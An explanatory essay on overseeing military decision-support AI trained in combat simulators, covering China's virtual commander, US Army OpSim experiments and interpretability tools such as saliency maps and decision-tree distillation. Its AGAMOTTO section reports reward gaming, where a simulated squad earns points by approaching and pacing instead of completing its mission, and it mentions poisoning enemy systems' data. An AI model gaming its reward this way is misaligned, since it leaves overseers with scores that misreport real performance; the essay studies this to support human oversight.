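# Oversight of military decision-support AI that learns in simulated battles

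## Military decision-support systems and simulated battles

A military decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options while a person keeps the authority to decide. Early versions, in the 1970s, relied on decision trees that specialists worked out by hand. Developers now train many of these systems on data, and some in simulated battles. These systems practise command in a combat simulator, which computes how a battle unfolds from orders, terrain, weapons and chance. A system may go through a million simulated battles before it proposes a plan to a human staff. What it learns is stored as a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it recommends one plan over another.

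### The virtual commander

The case that drew the most press attention is a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, in Shijiazhuang. Chen described it in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, a 2024 report for the South China Morning Post. The researchers gave the software supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It had no authority outside the wargames, and the researchers kept it strictly inside the laboratory. Only the Central Military Commission of the Communist Party may mobilise China's armed forces.

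According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*, the PLA wants to test its plans for places such as Taiwan and the South China Sea in simulation. A simulated campaign needs a senior commander to make decisions when things go wrong, and too few are available, so an AI commander stands in for them in these simulations. Its makers could adjust its personality, for example towards the risk-taking of General Peng Dehuai in the Korean War or towards a more cautious style. They also capped its memory, so that it discarded some of its knowledge when the store was full, much as a person forgets. It made plans by recalling similar situations and working from those.

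The public account rests on one Chinese paper and a run of press reports, some of which rely on each other. For example, Hawkins (2024) relied on the South China Morning Post for *Chinese scientists create the first AI military commander* and noted that the paper was available only in Chinese. The press dated the paper to May 2024. *Virtual commander’s operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) fits the description but is dated February 2025, well after the coverage. It is very probably the same work, because it has the same lead author, college and system name. An early online release would explain the different dates, though that is a guess.

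The paper's abstract is much drier than the news. Jia and colleagues propose a framework and a set of models of how a commander thinks and behaves, based on "natural decision-making" theory. This is presumably what psychologists in English call naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide under pressure by recognising a situation they have met before. The abstract reports no matches against human players and mentions neither a neural network nor any learning from rewards. Nothing in it corresponds to Chen's picture of a commander "learning and growing fast". Some of the team's later work is basic but useful infrastructure. *Research on structural representation method of joint operational plan for simulation experimentation* (Jia, Ge and Ming, 2025) sets out a way to turn a written plan into data that a simulator can process. The same three researchers also published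 *Mission planning in warfare operations oriented parallel simulation framework* in June 2025.

There is some precedent for press coverage exaggerating a Chinese military paper. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* rebutted another South China Morning Post story, about military researchers who had supposedly experimented on commercial language models. According to Pekingnology, the researchers had entered prompts like any other customer and recorded the answers.

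The Chinese team's claim to a world first is also too broad. In *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS*, Vakas, Prince and colleagues (2001) described a software commander for the Joint Warfare System, an American campaign simulation. It assessed the situation and chose a plan using rules that encoded military doctrine, and a companion model then biased the choice towards a particular leadership style. The Chinese team described something close to this more than twenty years later.

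The virtual commander therefore illustrates the job that armed forces want software to do, but it is a doubtful example of a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Software that works from stored cases could, in principle, show its users which case it retrieved, and users of the American system could view and change its rules. Inspection becomes difficult with systems that acquire their skill in another way.

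### Advice, plans and weapons

Command and control is the military's term for a commander's authority to direct forces, together with the staff, communications and procedures used to exercise it. Decision-support systems are part of command and control. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes their role using the "OODA loop", an American colonel's division of any decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Software helps with observing and orienting by turning raw intelligence into a picture of the battlefield, and with deciding by generating, evaluating and ranking courses of action.

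A course of action is a candidate plan that states which units do what, where and when. One plan might send a brigade across a river at two points before dawn while artillery fires on a third point as a feint. Another might delay the crossing a day until more bridging equipment arrives. The system produces a list of such plans, perhaps with a forecast of losses for each. The commander then picks one, changes one or rejects them all.

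Hsieh (2023), in *美中的科技競爭與兩用技術* (a study of dual-use technology in the US–China competition), observes that the US military often uses "wargame" and "simulation" interchangeably. He distinguishes computer-assisted wargames, which descend from board games and mainly train people to make decisions, from simulation models, which descend from operations research and compare plans using statistics from many randomised runs. A combat simulator can run overnight without the human players and adjudicator found in an ordinary wargame.

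People in a wargame also have a different aim from a system that learns in a simulator. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's journal, describes a magazine correspondent who watched officers play at the college in 1914 and insisted that they were playing to gain experience and profit from their mistakes, not to see who would win. A system that learns in a simulator is trained only to raise its score.

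Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Wood and colleagues treat the two separately and argue that objections to one kind of system often do not apply to another. Decision support is also harder to evaluate. Developers can test a program that recognises tanks on photographs whose contents they already know, but a campaign plan has no known correct answer to compare it with. After the battle, the staff knows how the chosen plan turned out but will never know how the rejected ones would have done. The reasons behind a plan are therefore more valuable, and their absence is harder to compensate for.

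Some products already on sale come close to the line between supporting a decision and making it. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* described a strike system from the Chinese arms maker Norinco that sends out drones, models the battlefield, tracks targets, devises the strike plan and distributes the firing data. According to the company's video, the system does nearly all of this autonomously and leaves the command to fire to people. A person still formally decides, but someone who only says yes or no at the end of this process has a much smaller part in the decision than someone who weighs three plans over a map. Official Chinese writing emphasizes the person's formal role. War on the Rocks noted in 2026 that the PLA's newspaper repeatedly says machines may draft options while final authority stays with the human commander.

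### Learning by practice

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The part that adjusts is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The network takes in a description of the battlefield (where the units are, how strong they are and what the sensors have detected) and produces an order.

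When training starts, the network's numbers are random, so its orders are nearly random too and can send tanks into lakes. The simulator computes the consequences, and a formula that the developers wrote, called the reward function, turns the result into a score. It might add points for ground taken and subtract them for losses. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make orders that led to higher scores more likely. After many repetitions, the orders begin to look like those of a skilled commander. US Army researchers have trained networks in roughly this way in a simulator named OpSim.

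The finished network is the policy, the trained rule that turns what the system observes into actions. The word is slightly misleading because nobody wrote the policy down. If the network holds a reserve back until the enemy commits, no programmer coded that principle. Training kept the numbers that produced the behaviour because they scored well. An order to hold the reserve looks the same whether the behaviour reflects something true about warfare or something true only of this simulator.

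### Inspection and audit

People who worry about such systems often ask for them to be "auditable", a word that covers two different requests. Inspection means examining a system's internal workings to learn why it produces an output. An audit is an independent check of whether the system meets stated requirements, and the auditor may use inspection, records or tests. A driving examiner, for example, audits a candidate by watching them drive in traffic for half an hour, and can pass or fail them without learning how their brain steers the car.

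An auditor can do a fair amount to assess a trained policy even if its parameters cannot be inspected. The developers can hand over the reward function, the simulator settings, the list of training battles and a log of every recommendation the system has made. The auditor can then run the policy on battles that the developers never saw.

Audits of decision-support systems that learn in simulated battles are weaker in two ways. First, an audit needs a stated requirement, and the requirements that are easy to state are the less interesting ones. An auditor can test whether a system ever sends vehicles over ground they cannot cross, but can hardly test whether it recommends sound plans. Second, auditors lack the long experience with people that a driving examiner can draw on. Someone who handles one roundabout well will almost certainly handle the next, and examiners know roughly how learners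 go wrong. Nobody has comparable experience with networks trained in a simulator, so a good record in a hundred test battles is weaker evidence of how the system will perform in the next one.

### Playing the enemy, exploring plans, advising in war

How much this unreliability matters depends on how the system is used. Armed forces can use a learning system to play the enemy in training, explore plans in advance, or advise on a live operation, and errors have more serious consequences in each use than in the one before.

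Chinese exercises call the enemy side the blue force. China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting*, published in 2019, suggested that a more intelligent blue force would make these exercises more valuable. It reported that a program named Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven games to one in September 2017 and top teams three to one that December. If an artificial enemy fights foolishly, officers waste training time and, worse, may learn a habit that works only against software. But no real units move in a simulated battle, and an instructor can spot the habit and correct it.

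The Chinese team designed the virtual commander to explore plans. A staff runs its candidate plans through the simulator many times and compares the results, so an error can make a weak plan rank too high. Over a thousand runs, good and bad luck average out, but a mistake in how the software commands or how the simulator computes losses recurs in every run. More runs then only make the wrong figure look more precise. And because the system's appeal is that it works with nobody in the loop, nobody may be watching when a simulated battle becomes absurd.

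The planners do have time to vary the assumptions, ask an experienced officer or try the plan on the ground. Taiwan does something similar. In *運用人工智慧技術導入電腦兵棋系統之研究* (a study of AI in computer wargaming), Chou and Lin, two serving officers, explain that the armed forces assess their options in a computer wargame before the annual Han Kuang exercise and then check them with real troops. A plan that fails at that stage does little harm beyond wasted fuel and some embarrassment, but even a real exercise doesn't test the plan against a real enemy.

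Most of that protection is lost in a live operation, but researchers are still working towards this use. In *Digital twin battlefield*, Xiong and Li (2025) write that present combat simulations lag behind events and cannot update their physical models. They propose a simulated battlefield that incoming data would keep current, to help headquarters make decisions. A secondary account by CW Pakistan (2026) describes an assistant from China's National University of Defense Technology that reportedly let a command team act 43 percent faster in a simulated beach landing. It also reportedly recalled vital data with over 90 percent accuracy under jamming, better than human commanders did. Those figures measure speed and recall, and don't show whether the team made better decisions.

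A commander in the field cannot rerun the battle with different assumptions and may have only minutes to judge the system's advice. The opponent also has a strong incentive to make that advice worse. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, Chang urges Taiwan's navy to do this to Chinese systems by contaminating their data and staging deceptions. An error in a live operation kills people, and the casualties may be the first sign of it.

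The same trained policy could serve all of these uses with little change, since a network that plays a convincing enemy already produces plans. China Brief suggested that early "AI commanders" in wargames might feed into decision support for real commanders, but warned that the step from game to battlefield would be hard because actual combat is much more complex. A program's record of beating officers in classroom wargames is a decent reason to keep using it in the classroom, but it is weak evidence that the program can advise a real commander on, for example, whether a brigade should cross a river.

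*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese defence experts are themselves concerned about the PLA's ability to develop trustworthy AI systems. When a human chief of staff proposes a plan, the commander can ask why, hear that the eastern road floods in spring, and send someone to look at the road. A trained network supplies a plan without giving a reason the commander can check. This raises the question of what can justify relying on advice whose reasons nobody can examine.

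## How a system learns to command in a simulator

The system learns a policy by repeating a short loop many millions of times. On each pass, the simulator supplies an observation, a list of numbers describing the battle at that moment, and the network outputs an action, such as an order sending a tank company north. The training program then updates the network using a reward based on the result, and the next pass starts from the new situation.

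### What training maximises

A commander who takes every quick gain can still lose the battle, so training has to count later rewards as well as immediate ones. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, a paper on a planning tool for small US Army units, gives the standard formula. At time step t the system observes the state sₜ, takes the action aₜ and receives the reward rₜ. The return Gₜ adds up that reward and all later ones, with each later reward scaled down:

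Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. The policy π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′. In a combat simulator, this accounts for chance events such as whether a shell hits, so two battles fought with identical orders can end differently. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Gₜ], which is the average return over all possible chance outcomes.

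With the discount factor γ set to 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. Whoever sets γ therefore decides how far ahead the software commander plans. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) mention an earlier experiment with small simulated attacks in which the choice of γ affected which principles of war, such as massing forces, the learned tactics followed.

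### Actor, critic and opponent

An order to hold back a reserve may pay off two hours later, after the system has issued a hundred other orders. The final score doesn't show which of them deserve the credit. Actor-critic learning deals with this by training two things together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), the return to expect from state s if the actor carries on as it does now. After each action, the training program works out the advantage A, which is how much better things went than the critic had estimated:

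A = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic values the current position at 3 points. The actor orders artillery fire, which destroys an enemy unit and earns 1 point, and the critic values the new position at 2.8. With γ at 0.99, the advantage is 1 + 2.77 − 3, or about 0.77. Because the advantage is positive, the program makes artillery fire more likely in similar positions; it would make it less likely if the advantage were negative. The program also corrects the critic, because the critic's estimates, like the actor's orders, are poor at first.

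The US Army Research Laboratory used two versions of this method, A3C and A2C. According to *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021), A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of the actor in parallel, so that training covers more situations in the same time. The copies send in their updates at different moments. A2C works similarly, but its copies send in their updates together.

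Training also needs an opponent. Developers can script the enemy's actions, have it follow a human plan, or let it learn too. In self-play, the system fights copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves. *Minibal* (2026) describes the best-known example, AlphaZero, a program that became extremely strong at Go, chess and shogi. Its network estimates how good a position is and suggests moves, and a search then looks ahead along the promising ones. Board games suit this method because their rules are exact and both players see the whole board, neither of which is true of a battle.

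### The OpSim experiment

The best-documented military case is an experiment that the Army Research Laboratory published. In *Peering Through the Fog of War*, Park, Logie and colleagues (2022) connected a learning policy to OpSim, a simulator that the contractor Cole Engineering Services had developed in 2018 for comparing plans written by people. OpSim plugs into the software that Army command posts already use and can run a five-hour brigade battle 270 times in just under three seconds.

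The battle, Tiger Claw, came from a course for captains at Fort Benning, Georgia. Blue, the friendly side in American usage, has a cavalry task force. It must seize several objectives around a dry river bed and neutralise a mechanised infantry battalion, so that a division can pass through to the east. Each side has 13 units, but Blue's are stronger overall, in line with the rule of thumb that an attacker needs odds of about three to one.

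At each step, the network received 37 numbers for each of Blue's 13 units, or 481 in all. These included the unit's position, damage and what its sensors had detected, with enemy equipment counted in ten categories. The team rescaled the numbers to a common range to keep a sensor range of up to 30,000 metres from outweighing a damage code with only three values. The network could choose from 14 actions, all ways of moving or firing, and the software blocked illegal ones such as firing without a target.

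The reward function added points for destroying enemy units and subtracted points for losing Blue ones. It also penalised units for being away from their objectives, or for moving at all if they had no objective. Park and colleagues point out that a reward based only on losses can produce a commander that avoids fighting whenever the risk looks too high.

The network began with random numbers and had no previous knowledge of weapons, terrain or rules, and the team describes the training as starting completely from scratch. But the team put the objective locations from a written operation order into the reward to speed up learning, so the system had to work out how to reach the objectives but not where they were.

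Training used the A2C method and a network with some memory of earlier steps. A hundred workers ran separate battles in parallel on a supercomputer and completed about a million in two weeks, equal to roughly 570 years of simulated fighting. Even at OpSim's speed, the same training would have taken months without parallel computing.

The team saved the policy at several points and made videos of how it fought. At the start, Blue's units wandered off in random directions.

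After 9 million steps, or 30,000 battles, the policy had learned to attack with its Apache helicopters. The ground units still failed to reach their objectives, but the helicopters were clearing a path for them. Training averaged 300 steps per battle, or about one round of orders per simulated minute.

By 126 million steps, or 420,000 battles, the policy had learned to use artillery. A tank company advanced towards the enemy headquarters and called for fire support on the way. The policy was now coordinating helicopters, tanks and artillery, which is roughly what the captains at Fort Benning learn to do.

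After 285 million steps and about 950,000 battles, a tank company took a northern route that was not in the human plan and reached the enemy's artillery early in the battle. The timing of the fight at one objective, Lion East, also differed from the plan. Blue reached its objectives with most of its strength intact, and in ten evaluation runs it destroyed the entire enemy force.

Park and colleagues say that the company went north to avoid detection and remove the artillery threat. This is a sensible interpretation of the videos, but it is their own, since the network produced movement orders without reasons.

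The northern route shows that this kind of training can find a workable plan that the human planners had not chosen. We can't tell whether it was better, because the paper gives no score for the human planners' own plan in the same battle. Blue also faced the same human-written enemy plan throughout, and the terrain and equipment never changed. The team had tried letting both sides learn, but each side kept adapting to the other, which made the results hard to analyse.

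### Comparisons with people and doctrine

The laboratory had earlier rebuilt Tiger Claw inside StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game. The game's siege tanks represented armour and its Banshee aircraft represented Army aviation, with standard military symbols replacing the original artwork. The team took weapon ranges from open sources but estimated damage and durability to keep the fight challenging for both sides. Blue earned 10 points for crossing the river bed or destroying an enemy unit, and lost 10 for retreating across the river bed or losing its own unit.

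Goecks and colleagues trained a policy with A3C in 8,000 battles against an opponent that followed hand-written rules. They then tested it in 100 battles and compared it with random orders and with a human player, who fought 10 battles. The policy scored about as well as the human, or slightly better, and lost fewer units. The human baseline is weak because it comes from one person playing ten battles, and Goecks and colleagues don't claim that this person was an expert.

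The same paper reports an earlier OpSim experiment that compared a learning system with a set of rules military experts had written from doctrine. The system trained on 212,000 battles in 44 hours, and each method was then used to command Blue in the same scenario. Blue's average losses fell from about 4 units under the doctrinal rules to 0.4 under the trained policy, while enemy losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The policy did this by fighting only with its tank and armoured infantry companies and keeping its vulnerable units out of contact.

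The paper's summary states that trained systems can "significantly outperform both human and doctrine-based baselines". The doctrine result supports this for one scenario, but the paper describes the result against the human baseline as comparable and slightly better. The two OpSim experiments produced quite different tactics in the same scenario, with armour doing the fighting in one and helicopters leading in the other. The team had changed the observations and the reward between the experiments, so an apparent discovery about war may partly reflect a change in the scoring.

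Other military researchers are more cautious. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) write that reinforcement learning has yet to surpass human or hand-coded commanders in combat simulations for wargaming. They say it works in small scenarios but often does badly in larger ones. The Army results fit this if Tiger Claw, with 13 units a side, counts as small.

### Dividing command among levels

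Large scenarios are hard to learn because the number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of units. If 13 units can each take any of 14 actions, they have 14¹³ possible combinations of orders at a single step, or about 800 trillion. Adding a unit multiplies that by 14. Black's dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning is probably insufficient for wargames with hundreds or thousands of units.

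Hierarchical learning divides the problem among levels, much as armies do. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) propose a commander, managers and operators. The commander sees a simplified picture of the whole battle and sets goals for the managers, who set narrower goals for the operators. Only operators move units on the map. Each level has fewer choices to learn, and developers can train the levels separately and reuse skills such as crossing open ground.

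Black and Darken's 2025 system is a simpler hybrid in which learned managers each direct three units that follow hand-written rules. A manager picks one of 49 areas on the map, and its units head there, attacking any enemy that comes within range. The manager chooses again only when all its surviving units have arrived, so it has far fewer decisions to learn from but also far fewer chances to make a mistake. Black and Darken tested the hybrid in Atlatl, a deliberately simple simulator in which units move between hexagons, and report that it performed significantly better overall.

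Having people write the units' fighting behavior limits what the system can discover. A learned manager could still send its units around by the north, but it could not invent a new way of fighting once they arrived. Even a fully learned hierarchy has this problem to some extent because, as Black and Darken acknowledge, the best solution to the divided problem may not be the best solution to the original one.

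Their 2024 paper also tried another approach, in which software chooses among several complete commanders during the game. A separate network for each commander predicts the final score if that commander takes over, and the commander with the best prediction gives the next order. This approach scored 62.6 percent better than the best single commander. It can switch styles at any moment, but every order still comes from an existing commander.

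### Learning from human examples

Imitation learning first trains the network to copy experts. AlphaStar, which reached the highest competitive level at StarCraft II, learned from hundreds of thousands of expert games as well as from self-play. Park and colleagues considered a similar approach with OpSim. It would have cut training time substantially, because the network would have begun with reasonable orders instead of random ones. They decided against it because they wanted unexpected solutions, and copying a human plan would have biased the search towards human ones. They therefore accepted the longer training that led to the northern route.

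Armed forces would struggle to train a system on recorded human games, as AlphaStar was at first, because a brigade commander leads very few brigade attacks, while online players generate huge numbers of recorded games.

British researchers rewarded novelty directly. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues describe a system they built to look for the enemy's most damaging replies to a friendly plan. In one of its two scenarios, the defence of a stretch of coast, they added a "curiosity" reward. A second network predicts what the simulator will do next, and the system earns a bonus whenever the prediction is wrong. Familiar situations become predictable and stop earning the bonus, which pushes the system towards unfamiliar ones. With curiosity and ordinary rewards combined, the system won 85 percent of its test battles, more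 than with either kind of reward alone. Training and testing took about 35 hours.

In the other scenario, an air attack on advancing armour, the trained policy won 91 percent of its battles, compared with 27 percent for a plan written by a user. Chance and colleagues warn that a real enemy commander might find the policy's risks unacceptable. This is less of a drawback for a tool meant to warn planners about surprises than it would be for one advising their own side.

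### AGAMOTTO and the six-hour limit

Most of this training took a day or more, and the main OpSim run took two weeks, but a squad or platoon leader usually has only a few hours to plan. Corbett's AGAMOTTO, a prototype from the US Military Academy, is meant to fit simulation and learning into that time. It takes a mission from the Tactical Assault Kit, the map and planning software that US forces already carry, recreates it in a simulator and is supposed to recommend a plan. Corbett set a limit of six hours and used a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

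The simulation part works at small scale. A leader can draw a route on the map and watch a simulated squad follow it through a copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's desert training centre in California. The results are rough because the simulated soldiers cannot scout ahead or take cover in buildings, but the simulation can help a leader estimate how long a move will take.

The learning half of Corbett's work failed. Corbett gave the squad one task, to destroy an enemy squad of about ten soldiers. The squad could observe only its own coordinates and those of its objective. Training ran at 50 times normal speed and finished in 3.8 hours, but the squad never destroyed the enemy. Corbett then tried four variations. All finished within the limit, but the squad didn't learn the mission in any of them.

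The best-scoring version averaged 8.66 points per battle and killed nobody, while the only version that killed anyone averaged 2.04. The reward function gave 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each soldier killed, but it also gave 0.002 points for every decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy. With no kills, approaching was the only way to earn points. Moving away lost only 0.0008, so even pacing back and forth raised the score slightly. Corbett's explanation is that training settled too early on a behaviour that was better than similar ones but well short of the best, and the reward function seems to have made that easy.

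Corbett now thinks that pure reinforcement learning is probably unsuitable for this job and proposes starting from the leader's own plan. One possible method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network to tell the leader's actions from the policy's, and rewards the policy when that network mistakes its actions for the leader's. This teaches the policy to act like the leader but does not directly reward mission success. The other, advantage-weighted actor-critic, copies recorded actions more strongly when the critic rates them highly, so the policy can in principle improve on the leader's plan. Corbett had tested neither method. Both would start with a single human example, whereas AlphaStar had hundreds of thousands, and a policy that starts from the leader's plan may well produce a similar plan.

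### Searching and writing instead of training

Some planning systems use a simulator without learning a policy. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. It decides where to place up to 16 platoons among 14 locations, which allows more than two quintillion arrangements. It simulates 256 varied arrangements and ranks them by the losses on each side. It then makes new ones by moving a platoon or combining two good arrangements, simulates those, and discards the worst. With ten platoons, it needs to examine only about 4,500 arrangements.

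This search can produce an arrangement that no officer had thought of, and it needs no weeks of training. But it learns nothing that carries over to other battles, so a different battle needs a new search. Staff can at least see where the ranking comes from, because the simulator calculates losses from US Army tables and applies stated rules. Those rules are crude, because they ignore terrain and weather and move the enemy along fixed routes whatever happens to it.

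Another shortcut is to use a language model, which has already learned, mostly from text, and needs no training on the battle at hand. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, which takes a mission as text or images, along with written military doctrine, and drafts courses of action within seconds. Because the model's fluency comes from what people have written about war, its plans can read like good doctrine even if they have never won a simulated battle.

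Language models also avoid a limitation that *IFPV* (2026) identifies in reinforcement learning, which usually needs its states, actions and rewards defined in advance. The OpSim network had room for 13 friendly units. Adding a fourteenth would have required a different network, whereas a staff officer using COA-GPT could add one by mentioning it. *IFPV* proposes a framework that generates plans and then verifies them as a separate step.

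Some designs would combine all of these methods. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose an architecture for a South Korean system in which a language model interprets the operational plan and other components help to develop and wargame courses of action. The system would use written rules as well as learned models, partly because commanders have to justify their decisions and learned models are hard to interpret. The paper notes that secrecy makes it difficult to tell how far any country has got with a working system.

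## Why people cannot read the trained system

An officer who wants to know why a trained policy recommends a plan can run into three obstacles. The first is a failure of access, where secrecy or a supplier's ownership keeps the officer from examining the system. The second is a failure of understanding, where the officer has the whole system but finds no reasons in it. The third is a failure of capacity, where there are too many decisions to examine or too little time. People tend to call all three the "black box" problem, but a remedy for one usually leaves the others in place.

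### Access, understanding and capacity

Access depends on who holds the code, the logs and the weights, which are the network's adjustable numbers. Wood and colleagues point out that the design of a military system may be classified or only partly public, so outside researchers often have to guess how it works. An armed force can also be left guessing about software it has bought if the supplier keeps the weights. Governments can remove this obstacle by requiring disclosure in contracts and giving auditors security clearances.

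Disclosing a trained network does little to help people understand it. An auditor can find and object to a line in an ordinary program such as "if fuel is below 20 percent, return to base", but a trained network has no such lines. It multiplies and adds its inputs through many layers, and each weight contributes a little to many different orders. *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2022) describes a network for a German combat simulator in which the small part that words the orders has about 340,000 weights. A person reading one weight per second could read them all in four days without learning anything more about the plan. Developers can make the system easier to understand by building it partly from readable rules, as Black and Darken did with their hybrid, or by using explanation methods on the finished network.

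Auditors would have too much to review even if every decision were clear. The same German team later trained a policy for a billion simulation steps in seven days. Watching those steps at one per second, without sleep, would take almost 32 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* described a request to industry for software that could run as many as 10,000 simulations for every decision, with an AI agent for "every entity" in the game. Auditors can examine a sample or use software that flags unusual cases. Either method makes the work manageable but can miss a rare and serious error. Better access can add to the work, because an auditor who obtains all the logs then has to review them.

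### Move 37

In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo won a game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaGo's move 37 in that game completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only the machine had.

Experts judge a move largely by comparing it with patterns they know, so an unfamiliar move looks wrong to them whether it is brilliant or a blunder. Go players could find out which it was because the game was over within hours and they could replay the position as often as they liked. A military staff can't check an equally strange battle plan this way. If the staff rejects every plan that looks wrong, it gives up whatever the system has learned beyond the staff's own knowledge, which was the reason for training it. If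 it accepts such plans, it also accepts the system's mistakes.

Defenders of these systems can reply that people often judge a result without knowing how anyone found it. Anyone can check two factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them took a supercomputer. People can also count how often it rained when a weather model predicted rain, without reading the model itself.

This reply holds when checking an answer is much easier than finding one and the check does not depend on the system. It also holds when there is a long record of similar cases, as with weather forecasts. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because people can establish the truth about a chess position much more easily than about a question at the frontier of science or medicine.

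A military plan only partly meets these conditions. For OpSim's northern route, engineers could check the ground and logisticians the fuel, but nobody could check in advance whether a real enemy would leave the route poorly defended. Rerunning the plan in OpSim would only repeat any error in the simulator. So the staff would like to know the reasons for the plan, to judge whether it is good as well as feasible.

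### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of the input most influenced an output. For an image, it is a heat map laid over the picture. For the OpSim network, it would give a score to each of the 481 numbers describing Blue's units.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for measuring how inputs affect a network's output into three families. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Perturbation methods alter part of the input and measure how the output shifts. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of the chosen action and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, so that the shares always add up to the original score. If "fire artillery" had a score of 10, for example, the enemy headquarters might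 receive 6 points, the nearest tank company 3 and everything else a combined 1.

An auditor who can run a copy of the policy can use perturbation methods even if the supplier keeps the weights secret, but needs the weights to use the other methods.

Researchers have usually made a few maps of a finished system and interpreted them by eye, so they can easily see what they expect to see. Beylier and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Atrey and colleagues that researchers had experimentally verified only 7 percent of such interpretability claims.

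To make the practice more reliable, Beylier and colleagues examined four learning algorithms, including the A2C method used with OpSim, on four Atari games. For each object, such as the ball or the paddle, they added up the relevance of its pixels and averaged the total over 50 game images. They repeated this during training with the same images, so any change in the averages had to come from the network. They also reproduced their main results with other saliency methods, because different methods can produce different maps and there is no correct map to compare them with.

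The team also checked the maps against behaviour in the game Breakout. They changed the colours of the bricks, and of the score display and wall above them, to see whether the objects an agent attended to were related to how well it coped. They report that differences in the maps corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour across their case studies, which also included a version of Pong and a simulated human body. The maps also revealed strategies that the reward had encouraged by accident.

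Beylier and colleagues state that these attention profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses the features they highlight. Even when the policy does use a feature, the profile doesn't show for what purpose. A high score on a bridge is consistent with a plan to cross it, destroy it or avoid it.

### Distillation into decision trees

Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. The simple model is often a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. One question might be whether an enemy unit is within three kilometres.

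*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common procedure that requires only a policy researchers can run. They let the policy play, record each situation with the action the policy chose, and fit a decision tree to the records. When the tree then plays, its mistakes lead it into situations that the policy rarely reached, so the researchers add the actions the policy would have chosen there to the records and fit the tree again.

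The usual test of a decision tree is its fidelity, the share of fresh situations in which it picks the same action as the network. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) measured fidelity for teams of simulated drones that exchanged messages and had to capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid within 200 steps. The researchers fitted a tree for each drone to 100,000 recorded decisions. With five drones, fidelity on another 20,000 decisions was 97.9 percent.

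Each decision tree had about 1,800 questions. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract pieces of 8 to 15 questions about collisions. An auditor can read a piece that size, but only if they already know which danger to look for.

The result also depended on the researchers' ideas about what matters. The tree's fidelity was 78.2 percent when its only input was the drones' raw observations. To reach 97.9 percent, Farooq and Iqbal had to supply 50 features of their own, such as the distance to the nearest target. A tree can describe a policy only in terms that people have supplied. This is a problem if the policy has learned something like move 37, for which people had no term.

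Small disagreements also add up. A tree that differs from the network in 2.1 percent of decisions will differ about four times per drone over 200 steps, and one different move can change everything after it. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound on the probability p of an accident:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Hε

With H, the number of steps, at 200 and ε, the rate of disagreement, at 0.021, the bound adds 4.2 to the tree's probability. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. They therefore ran the networks directly for 10,000 games. The collision rate was 0.2 percent, close to the 0.3 percent they had calculated from the trees. But the networks captured all three targets in 48.2 percent of games, compared with 43.8 percent for the trees. About two-thirds of the disagreements occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication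 range. The trees therefore matched the networks least closely in crowded situations, where coordination is hardest and an explanation would be most useful.

Shorter decision trees can be much less accurate copies of a network. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, reduced a network that reconfigures a power grid to a tree with 100 endpoints. Engineers can read the tree, but it matched the network's first choice in only 78.3 percent of test situations. The tree's choice was among the network's top three 99.9 percent of the time, so an engineer could use it to learn how the network generally behaves but not to explain a particular decision.

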